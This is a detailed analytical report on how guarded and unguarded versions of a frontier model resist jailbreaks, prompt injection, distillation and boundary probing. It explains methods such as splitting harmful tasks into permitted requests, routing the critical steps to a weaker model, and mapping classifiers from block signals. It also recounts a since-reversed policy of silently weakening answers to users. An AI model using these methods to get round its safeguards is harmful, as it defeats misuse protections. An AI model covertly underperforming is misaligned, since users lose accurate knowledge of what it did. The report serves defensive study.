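If a task has ten steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, rewinding to retry a failed step reduces the work, on average, from 1,024 attempts at the whole task to 20 attempts at single steps. Anthropic acknowledges that real attackers can break a task into pieces in this way, and it let its automated attacker do so.

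The formula assumes that the steps are independent, but a good classifier makes them less independent. 10a Labs tried established jailbreaks on a ransomware task and found that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern once enough pieces appeared together. This makes later steps harder than earlier ones. An attacker can avoid this only by keeping the pieces apart, and then has to assemble them elsewhere.

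ALICE found a different weakness in the safeguards, which blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Its testers could not complete any of the assigned tasks, but inconsistent blocking gives an attacker a reason to rephrase and try again, so a developer should test each borderline request several times.

### The bypass that officials claimed in June

Officials claimed that the bypass that led to the June suspension unlocked all of Mythos 5's cyber abilities. If it did, it was far more serious than any of these results and close to a universal jailbreak, which none of the outside testers had found.

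Anthropic disputed this and added a classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had still found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.

Neither statement rules out a lesser leak. "Critical" is the top level of Anthropic's own severity scale, so a serious jailbreak could fall below it. A 99% block rate may also be too low to stop someone who needs only one answer. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure also applies to one known technique, and a tester would need to try variations to find out whether the classifier had learned the general pattern.

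### The tests of Fable 5.1

Before launching Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic revised its automated test. It removed two tasks, added seven, and ran the test eight times on each model to reduce the effect of chance. The tasks included ransomware, data theft, remote control of compromised machines, and self-replicating programs. Software checked whether the attacker had reached each goal. Anthropic could not compare the new results with June's 5%, so it also retested Fable 5. The two models were about equally robust.

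Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task required an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The testers got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks.

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one of the 11 sessions was ordinary repair work, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each permitted. Six of those ten produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers used a second, less capable model for the critical steps that turned the material into a working exploit.

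Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided. The review does not establish this, though it is plausible for well-known flaws such as Log4Shell, the target in one of the four sessions. Testers could check with a simple control, giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same number of hours without help from Fable 5.1. If it did worse alone, the difference would be the capability that leaked. That leak would be hard to block because Fable 5.1 never received a request that broke the rules.

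10a Labs ran more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains on a wide range of red-teaming strategies. In 24 scenarios with known flaws, Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic allows, but not to write a working exploit. Shade also asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

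*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had previously received models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and data about the classifiers, and its findings had led to changes in Anthropic's defences. It can still find weaknesses after a release, but by then attackers can be looking for them too.

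A developer has to repeat these tests for each new model, even if the design stays the same. A probe reads the internal states of one model, so results for Fable 5.1 cannot show how well the guard on Fable 5.2 works.

### Testing harmless work

A developer also has to measure false alarms, because a guard that blocked everything would pass every jailbreak test. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the undisguised harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test, so that test is now too easy to show whether later classifiers are better. To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related traffic and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

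False alarms can also lower a model's score on work that has nothing to do with security. The technology blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which its cyber safeguards intervened.

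paddo treats the five points as the price of Fable 5.1's safeguards, but Anthropic's explanation refers to "earlier, less precise" ones, so the launch version may cost less. The gap is also uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, and if the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that uncertainty, and a developer could remove most of the rest by reporting how many tasks the classifiers interrupted.

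### How safe the fallback model is

When a classifier on Fable 5.1 flags a cyber request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. In June, the automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of its tasks, so someone the classifiers block from Fable may still get harmful help from the fallback. This does not leak Mythos-level capability, because Opus 4.8 was already public. However, a 5% success rate against Fable 5 does not measure how often attacks succeed against the whole product.

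In its launch tests on undisguised cyber tasks, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the results do not cover the fallback. With the fallback on, Opus 4.8 may continue from work that Fable 5 has already done in a long session, and get further than it would from a fresh start.

In Anthropic's alignment tests, Mythos 5.1 on its own also behaved slightly better than Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks. Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5.1 would have turned down some of the requests that a fallback model went on to answer. paddo quotes this finding but leaves out Anthropic's qualification that the fallback models may be less capable of giving dangerous help.

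paddo's summary goes further and states that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. These attacks were prompt injections, which differ from jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in something that a user's AI agent will read, such as an email. The agent might then forward the user's private messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker takes control of an honest user's agent, but does not gain access to the capability that the guard protects.

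The claim is true of the two coding tests but not of the others. The table gives the results without the extra probes Anthropic uses to detect prompt injections. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentages Anthropic reports.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Answered by a fallback model | Successful attacks on fallback answers | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
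| Gray Swan's benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding, first attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |

paddo's own article contradicts its summary by reporting that 21 of 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback, which leaves eight that did not. It also assigns those figures to the computer-use test, when they come from the browser test.

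Even so, the fallback looks like a weakness. In the browser test, attacks were roughly 14 times as likely to succeed when the fallback answered as when Fable 5.1 did. In the coding tests, the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

The difference in results may not be due entirely to the models. The classifiers selected which requests went to Opus 4.8, so the two models faced different attacks. Gray Swan had trained the first coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so these attacks may have been better suited to attacking Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would require running the same attacks against Mythos 5.1 and Opus 4.8 with the classifiers off.

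Adding Anthropic's prompt-injection probes reduced the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 once Anthropic switched on those probes and a second classifier that checks the agent's actions. Only one attack got through the same protection on Fable 5, and it did so after a switch to Opus 4.8.

A developer wants a fallback model that is weak at the forbidden tasks, but an older and weaker model may also be easier to hijack. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in the same coding scenarios with reasoning mode on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts. With the probes added, the rate was 15.76%, slightly worse than Fable 5.1's. A developer comparing fallback models would therefore need to test each one for dangerous skills and, with the product's other safeguards on, for vulnerability to prompt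 injection.

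## Rebuilding the capability from either version's answers

Testers of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 tried to get forbidden answers out of the public version. Someone who wants the capability in their own model may not need forbidden answers. They can train that model on answers the guard rightly allows, then run it without safeguards.

Anyone trying to copy the model's capability can collect answers from the guarded version, but its classifiers block most of the dangerous ones. The unguarded version's answers can include finished exploits, but only vetted customers have access to that version.

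### Learning from harmless answers

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model could learn about chemical weapons from harmless chemistry. The researchers started with open models, whose weights anyone can download, that had been altered to never refuse. These models attempt any task but often get the chemistry wrong. In the main experiment, the researchers removed any compound that looked useful for weapons, then fine-tuned the models on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to about 5,000 harmless questions.

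They then set eight tasks about making and handling chemical weapons, taken from Anthropic's 2025 work on Constitutional Classifiers, and calculated how much of the gap the training had closed:

share of gap = (score after training − score before) / (frontier model's score − score before)

The frontier model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbroken so that it would answer. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, closed 38.8% of the gap, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B closed 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on the open models' own answers, helped much less and sometimes made the models worse. The gain therefore came mainly from Claude's answers, not from the extra training itself.

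The formula has the same form as the recovered share, but it uses the untrained open model as its baseline, and an attacker may already have a better model. Suppose the untrained Llama scores 0, the trained Llama scores 38.8 and the jailbroken Claude scores 100. If the attacker could already use another model that scores 30, the training has gained 8.8 of the remaining 70 points, a recovered share of about 13%.

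The scores are also rough. The older grading method counted technical keywords and caught only 10.5% of the mistakes that the researchers planted in good answers. In their new method, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each part of an answer with reference answers. This method agreed with chemical weapons experts on 88% of the pairs they judged, compared with 72% for always choosing the longer answer. But it still missed about half of the planted mistakes, and a single wrong solvent or temperature can ruin a procedure. The 38.8% is a share of a score for written instructions, and someone who followed them might still fail.

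### Better teachers, more data and closer subjects

The table shows what Llama 3.3 70B gained from other training material. The question sets differ between some rows, so the closest comparisons are between the second and third rows and between the last two.

| Source of the training answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, harmless chemistry | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, openly harmful chemistry | 50.9% |
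| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the closest harmless chemistry | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biology | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more distant branch of chemistry | 11.2% |
| A Claude system behind Anthropic's early classifiers | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet without those classifiers | 47.2% |

Kaunismaa and colleagues got a better student with each newer model from Anthropic or OpenAI that they tried as the teacher. But they still measured the gap up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a stronger model wrote the answers, which is how the student could reach about 180% on one task. The 71.1% therefore shows that an open model becomes more dangerous as its teachers improve, but not that it gets closer to its teacher. If an unrestricted Claude 4 Opus were 1.8 times as far ahead of the untrained Llama as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, the student would have closed 71.1 / 1.8, or about 40%, of its teacher's lead, which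 is nearly the same share as before.

Scores on some tasks were still rising at 10,000 examples, while on others they levelled off after 500. An attacker who wants more data only has to pay for more answers.

The student model learned much less from answers about biology than from answers about chemistry, although the two were similar in style and length, so it was not just learning to imitate Claude's style. Developers might therefore need a guard that covers only the fields nearest to the dangerous one.

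The last two rows are less encouraging. The early system's classifiers refused 99.92% of the researchers' first set of harmless chemistry questions. The researchers then wrote a different set, collected 4,035 answers, and used them to train a student as good as the one they had trained without classifiers.

On Fable, the fallback model answers most biology and chemistry questions, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the fallback for those subjects is now Opus 5. Someone collecting chemistry answers from Fable would mostly get Opus 5's answers, which are already available to the public and add nothing to the recovered share. Fable's own capability could still leak through questions that the classifiers do not recognise as chemistry, and through abilities that no classifier covers, such as general reasoning and ordinary programming.

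### Splitting a task between two models

An attacker can also combine two models without training either. Many harmful tasks consist of a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful one. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the hard part to a guarded frontier model and the easy part to a weak model that would comply.

In one experiment, the goal was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The experiment used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. The table gives each weak model's success rate alone, using whichever of two methods did better, and when combined with the smallest and largest Claude 3 models.

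| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded on its own because it refused. Llama 2 70B's success rate rose from 3% alone to 43% with Claude's help, the largest gain in the experiment. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks and gained only six percentage points.

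The last two columns matter more than the first for a developer deciding whether to release a stronger model. Llama 2 70B did only 3.7 points better with Opus than with Haiku, and the standard error of that difference is about four points. An attacker who could already use Haiku would have gained little from the release of Opus. But these problems were at the level of an advanced programming class, and Haiku could handle most of them. A stronger model could help much more on a task like a browser exploit, where Mythos 5 is far ahead.

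Jones and colleagues also found combinations of models that wrote hacking scripts and manipulative tweets better than either model alone. In some of these experiments, the weak model itself divided up the task. The study's limits include its artificial problems and its use of a language model as judge, but neither is likely to explain a 40-point jump.

In the four sessions where Trajectory Labs got working exploits with Fable 5.1's help, a second, less capable model also did the critical steps. Splitting tasks this way gives the attacker the frontier model's full ability on the harmless part. But the attacker has to return to the frontier model for every new task, which gives the developer more chances to notice, while an attacker who has trained a model on Claude's answers can use it without contacting Claude again.

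### What a vetted customer could copy

A customer with the unguarded version can collect answers that directly show the restricted skill. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, openly harmful answers closed 50.9% of the gap, about one and a half times as much as the closest harmless ones (33.7%). This is only a rough guide to cybersecurity, because the experiment tested only written answers, while the valuable material in cybersecurity is a long record of a model running tools, reading errors and trying again.

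The cost of collecting such material is easier to estimate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same prices for both versions: $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, and $0.20 per million tokens that the system has recently read and stored. The estimate below uses these prices, but the lengths and the number of long sessions are assumptions.

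| Illustrative purchase | Assumed length of each | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 answers, as in the main chemistry experiment | 100 tokens in, 2,000 out | about $400 |
| 100,000 detailed answers | 2,000 in, 5,000 out | about $22,000 |
| 10,000 long security sessions | 100,000 new tokens in, 100,000 out, 10 million reread | about $68,000 |
| 16 million exchanges, the size of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February | 2,000 in, 5,000 out | about $3.5 million |

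For one long session, the calculation is:

0.1 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 + 10 × $0.20 = $6.80

The 10 million reread tokens come from a session of 100 turns in which the model rereads an average of 100,000 tokens of history each turn. The estimate leaves out failed sessions, the cost of training the student, and any charge for storing the history.

Price is therefore a weak barrier, and prices have fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Quartz (2026). At those prices, the last purchase would cost about $10.8 million. A security company that uses Mythos every day might not need to buy anything extra, because it could train on records of its own work.

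However, the output tokens the customer pays for include the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic does not show. If reasoning made up half of the output, the customer could train on only the other half.

### Which protections stay on for Mythos

Several protections against distillation apply to both versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, neither model ever returns its raw reasoning, and customers can get only a summary or nothing. On version 5.2 of both models, the encrypted record of the reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. Anthropic also keeps 30 days of traffic from both models so it can search past conversations for signs of copying.

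It is less clear whether the distillation classifier stays on in Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, which suggests that the other classifiers remained. But its developer guide says Mythos 5 "does not include these classifiers", referring to Fable's safety classifiers, and treats classifier refusals as an issue only for Fable customers.

The guide for version 5.2, however, suggests that Mythos does have classifiers, since it advises Mythos customers to handle refusals and check which category caused them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists no Mythos model as having classifiers, but it also omits Fable 5.2, which does have them, so the list is probably out of date. Most likely, Mythos 5 launched without the distillation classifier, and Mythos 5.2 has at least some classifiers, though perhaps not that one.

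If the classifier is off, Anthropic relies more on knowing who its customers are and on those customers having something to lose. A company that copied Mythos could lose its access and face a lawsuit, while someone using a false identity would lose only an account.

### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They mostly targeted Claude's skill in coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

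OpenAI had made a similar complaint earlier that month in a memo to a US House committee. The company said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect the models' answers automatically.

The researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that DeepSeek's share of the campaigns, about 150,000 exchanges, was large enough to matter much to its models as a whole. That is plausible for a general-purpose model. But 150,000 exchanges is 30 times as many as the chemistry students trained on, so it could be plenty for one narrow skill.

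In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic reported much larger numbers and accused seven Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
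| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the figure Lambert had thought small, but the exchanges were of different kinds. Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved at least part of the responses. SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers. A developer cannot prevent that by blocking SenseTime's accounts, because the original requests came from ordinary users.

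These counts measure how much the labs collected but not how much their models improved. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude's answers in training three generations of its Qwen models, but nobody outside Alibaba can compare those models with versions trained without that data. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the issue. In February it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for chip export controls, which it already supported.

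Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This claim matters more for dangerous capability than the counts do, but Anthropic gives no figures for it. Kaunismaa and colleagues found instead that gains fell quickly as the subject moved away from the target. Both findings could be right. A few thousand answers may teach mostly facts and habits from one field, while millions of worked solutions may improve the reasoning a model uses in every field. If so, no classifier for dangerous subjects could prevent that improvement in reasoning, because the exchanges would be about other subjects.

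### The attempt on Fable

Only one misuse case in the September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it concerned the guarded version. Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) tried to copy Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM 5.3. Anthropic does not give Fable's version number, but the report covers activity up to August, when Fable 5 was the only Fable model publicly available.

Zhipu's researchers built hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws and wanted frontier models to solve them. Fable's cyber safeguards hampered the attempt, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. It then used another US developer's leading model to produce the solutions and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees switched expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

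This is evidence that a guard against misuse can also protect against copying, at least for the subject it covers. But it comes from one attempt, described by Anthropic, whose guard held, and Anthropic does not say how many answers Zhipu got before it stopped. Zhipu was also looking for answers that openly showed hacking skill, which Fable's classifiers are designed to catch. A campaign for Fable's general coding ability would have faced only the distillation safeguards. Zhipu still got its training material from a competitor, so GLM 5.3 may have gained the skill even though Fable leaked little or nothing.

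Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The labs it accuses of distillation could open accounts to use Opus, but these models require approval. The lack of detected attempts is weaker evidence that approved customers aren't distilling the models, because a security company that saved its own sessions for training would look like any other security company.

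### Detecting the copying and limiting its volume

A single distillation request usually looks harmless, so developers search for patterns across many requests. In February, Anthropic said it looks for huge numbers of similar prompts about one narrow skill, accounts with shared payment methods or synchronised timing, and attempts to draw out the model's reasoning. It then blocks the requests and bans the accounts.

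The labs responded by spreading their traffic across many accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace activity to an organisation before acting, so it can remove all of the organisation's accounts together.

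Rate limits have the same weakness. The number of accounts that a copier needs is:

accounts = exchanges wanted / (daily limit per account × days)

Collecting 16 million exchanges in 60 days would take about 2,700 accounts if each were limited to 100 a day. A limit of 10 a day would raise that to about 27,000, close to the number the February campaigns used, but would make the service useless to many honest customers.

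Usage limits should work better on the unguarded version. A vetted organisation cannot invent thousands of others, so it can collect more answers only by using its own accounts more heavily, which the developer can see. But the chemistry experiment needed only about 5,000 answers. The accounts in the February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each, so eight of them could have collected that many. Any limit loose enough for professional use would therefore fail to stop someone who wants to copy one narrow skill.

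### Hiding the reasoning

Current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is valuable for training because it shows the steps as well as the result, and much of the copying described in the September report targeted it. Alibaba got Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to include their reasoning in the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover reasoning that Anthropic had meant to hide.

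Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that worked. Even if a guard stopped 99.9% of such techniques, about 12 would succeed, and a copier can reuse each one until the developer notices.

Anthropic has since made extracting the model's reasoning harder and more expensive. Starting with Fable 5.1, it restricts changes to earlier parts of a conversation, a method copiers had used. Extraction requests now get no answer, even from the fallback model, and Anthropic charges for them even when it blocks them before any output. It considers the charge fair because these blocks rarely affect innocent users.

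These measures protect the reasoning but not the answers. The chemistry students learned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no separate reasoning to hide. In cybersecurity, the record of an agent's commands also shows many of the steps, and customers need that record to check the work. Hiding the reasoning probably reduces what a copier learns from each session, but Anthropic has not published a measurement of the reduction.

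### Altering the answers

A developer could also change the answers so that they are useful to read but bad to train on. Savani and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Their method adjusts the probability with which the model picks each token:

new probability ∝ p(token) × exp(λ × d(token))

Here d(token) estimates how much worse a student would become at some test after training on that token, and λ sets how strongly this estimate counts. The developer can't see the real student, so it calculates d with a small stand-in model. The developer shifts the stand-in's weights in the direction that makes the stand-in worse at the test, then measures how much more likely the token becomes.

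Suppose two words would each continue a sentence well and each have a probability of 45%. If d is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and λ is 1, the model will choose the first, which is more harmful to copy, about 2.7 times as often as the second. A nonsensical word with a probability of 0.01% would remain very rare. The method mostly exploits choices that make little difference to the reader.

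In tests of small models on math problems, students trained on the altered text did clearly worse than students trained on ordinary text from an equally accurate teacher. Raising λ made the students do even worse, but it eventually lowered the teacher's accuracy too.

The method is a poor fit for the two versions of a frontier model. Savani and colleagues altered the reasoning, which Anthropic already hides. To affect what a copier of Fable or Mythos collects, the developer would have to alter the answers, and a security team cannot accept code that is deliberately made slightly worse. The copier can also easily check code by running each program and discarding those that fail. The effect may also shrink if the real student differs from the stand-in.

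| Defence | Copying on an industrial scale | Copying one skill with a few thousand answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting patterns across accounts | Raises the cost, but labs have replaced banned accounts | Weak, because the volume looks normal |
| Rate limits | Weak on the public version, stronger for vetted customers | Very weak |
| Hidden reasoning | Useful, though labs have recovered some of it | Partial, because final answers can be enough |
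| Altered answers | Promising in small tests | Uncertain, and could harm honest customers |
| Misuse classifiers with a fallback | Protect only the subjects they cover | Good where the classifiers recognise the subject |

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, the student learns from what the answers contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the answers. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the model on them. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In other tests, a model trained to behave badly also passed on some of that behaviour through numbers.

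The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models (the models before final training). It did occur between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues explain this pattern with a theorem.

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs on some set of prompts respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small step of training the student to copy those outputs moves its weights by:

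student's step = η × JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply this step by Δ:

Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves closer, whatever the prompts are about. For example, suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's change is (2, 1). If the output on a number prompt is the sum of the weights, the teacher's output is 3 higher than the student's. A step with η = 0.1 moves the student's weights by (0.3, 0.3). Both weights move towards the teacher's, although the student was trained only on their sum. If one of those weights also affects how readily the model refuses, its refusals will change too.

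The argument depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point. The same weight has a different function in a model with a different base, so learning to match the teacher's numbers gives the student no information about the teacher's refusals. Qwen or Kimi trained on Claude's answers should therefore learn little beyond what those answers show, which fits the finding that the subject of the answers matters so much.

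The main risk is to developers that train one of their own models on another's answers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber, for example, share a base and differ partly in how readily they refuse. If OpenAI trained the public model on harmless answers from the cyber model, it might pick up some of the cyber model's permissiveness, and a filter for dangerous content would find nothing to remove. Cloud and colleagues did not test refusal of cyber requests or skill at writing exploits, so the size of this risk is unknown.

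Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so such data cannot transfer a difference in weights from one to the other. A developer that keeps two sets of weights can reduce the risk by distilling into a randomly initialized model, as Lee and colleagues did in one of their unlearning experiments.

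## What someone learns by comparing the two versions

Comparison is the only one of the four routes that needs both versions, so shipping both makes it possible. A copier, for example, can train on answers from either version alone. How much an observer learns from the comparison depends on whether they can see only the text of the answers, the output probabilities, or the weights.

Few people have a reason to compare the two versions. Anyone vetted for Mythos can also open an ordinary Fable account, but they already have the capability that a comparison might help unlock. They would gain only if they wanted to help someone without access, or expected to lose their own. A vetted biologist who wanted help with hacking would learn nothing from the comparison, because both accounts would have the cyber safeguards on.

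There is very little evidence on this route, and there seems to be no public report of a real attack that worked by comparing a model's guarded and unguarded versions. Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cyber skills involved only the guarded version. But such an attack would be hard to recognise, because a security company might also send the same request to both versions to check which of its work the guarded version blocks.

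A controlled trial would be more informative. The developer would give one red team both versions and another only the public one, allow them the same hours, and see whether the first team recovered more of the withheld capability from the public version. No developer appears to have published such a trial.

### What the text gives away

An observer who sees only text can still sort requests by how each version responds.

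| Public version | Unguarded version | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | The guard does not cover the request, or missed it |
| Blocks the request or switches models | Answers | The safeguards that the developer lifted were the barrier |
| Blocks the request or switches models | Refuses | The model would probably have refused even without those safeguards |
| Refuses | Answers | The two versions probably differ in training or instructions |

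OpenAI published a comparison like this in August, using a request for a tool to get past the password protection on a Mac and read the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in nearly the same words with its system-level safeguards on and off, so its refusal came from its training. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. This is a single example that OpenAI chose, but it is consistent with the tiny difference between Sol's two completion rates.

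Fable 5's fallback notices show which requests triggered a classifier, so an outsider can find much of the classifiers' boundary without Mythos, the unguarded version. Someone who has both versions can also see the answer that the classifier prevented, or find that the model would have refused anyway.

A notice that either appears or doesn't carries at most one bit of information, which is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If the guard blocks a request with probability p, the observer learns on average:

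H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One request reveals at most one bit when its two possible outcomes are equally likely, but only 0.29 bits when one of them has a 5% chance, because the observer can usually guess the result. Picking out one of a million possibilities takes about 20 bits, which requires at least 20 requests at 50% or about 70 at 5%. A classifier's boundary can have far more than a million shapes, so mapping it takes many more requests.

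Anthropic's API also returns the category of a blocked request. If each of Fable 5's four guarded subjects has its own category, a response has five possible outcomes (no block, or a block in one of four categories) and could carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. In practice the category adds little information, because people usually know whether they asked about biology or hacking.

The requests that reveal the most are also easy to notice. Suppose someone triggers the guard in ten of 20 sessions. If each session independently had a 5% chance of triggering it, roughly the average rate when Fable 5 launched, the chance of at least ten such sessions would be about one in 90 million. But a security tester whose normal work triggers the guard in 40% of sessions would have at least ten about a quarter of the time. A developer that banned people for their trigger rate alone would lose many honest testers,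 so it also has to look for patterns such as long runs of nearly identical requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack defeated classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI by learning only whether they blocked each input. The attack needed roughly 660,000 to 800,000 queries, made on accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, a developer that watched for patterns across requests would have many chances to stop it.

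OpenAI's API gives most customers less than one bit of information per request about what it treats as suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend access to its most cyber-capable models once suspicious activity passes a threshold. A customer who loses access after 50 requests can't tell which of them counted toward it. Organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain can also get an error for a single suspicious request. They therefore learn more about which requests are flagged, while OpenAI presumably has less history in which to look for probing.

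### Visible and silent fallback

A developer can withhold even that one bit by weakening answers without telling the user. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 on June 9. It disclosed in one paragraph of the 319-page system card that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, and would not notify the user.

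*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists the methods as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal state, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic had kept its safeguards invisible partly to prevent probing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and ship them quickly, with very few false alarms. This argument makes sense for a guard with a safety margin. If people can find the guard's boundary, the developer has to set it well short of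 the dangerous requests, so that anything just outside it is still harmless. A smaller margin may be enough when the boundary is hidden.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours. A user who got a weak answer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguard had intervened. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI also pointed out that Anthropic could still use its top model for its own AI research. By June 11, Anthropic had apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, as one would expect from its original argument.

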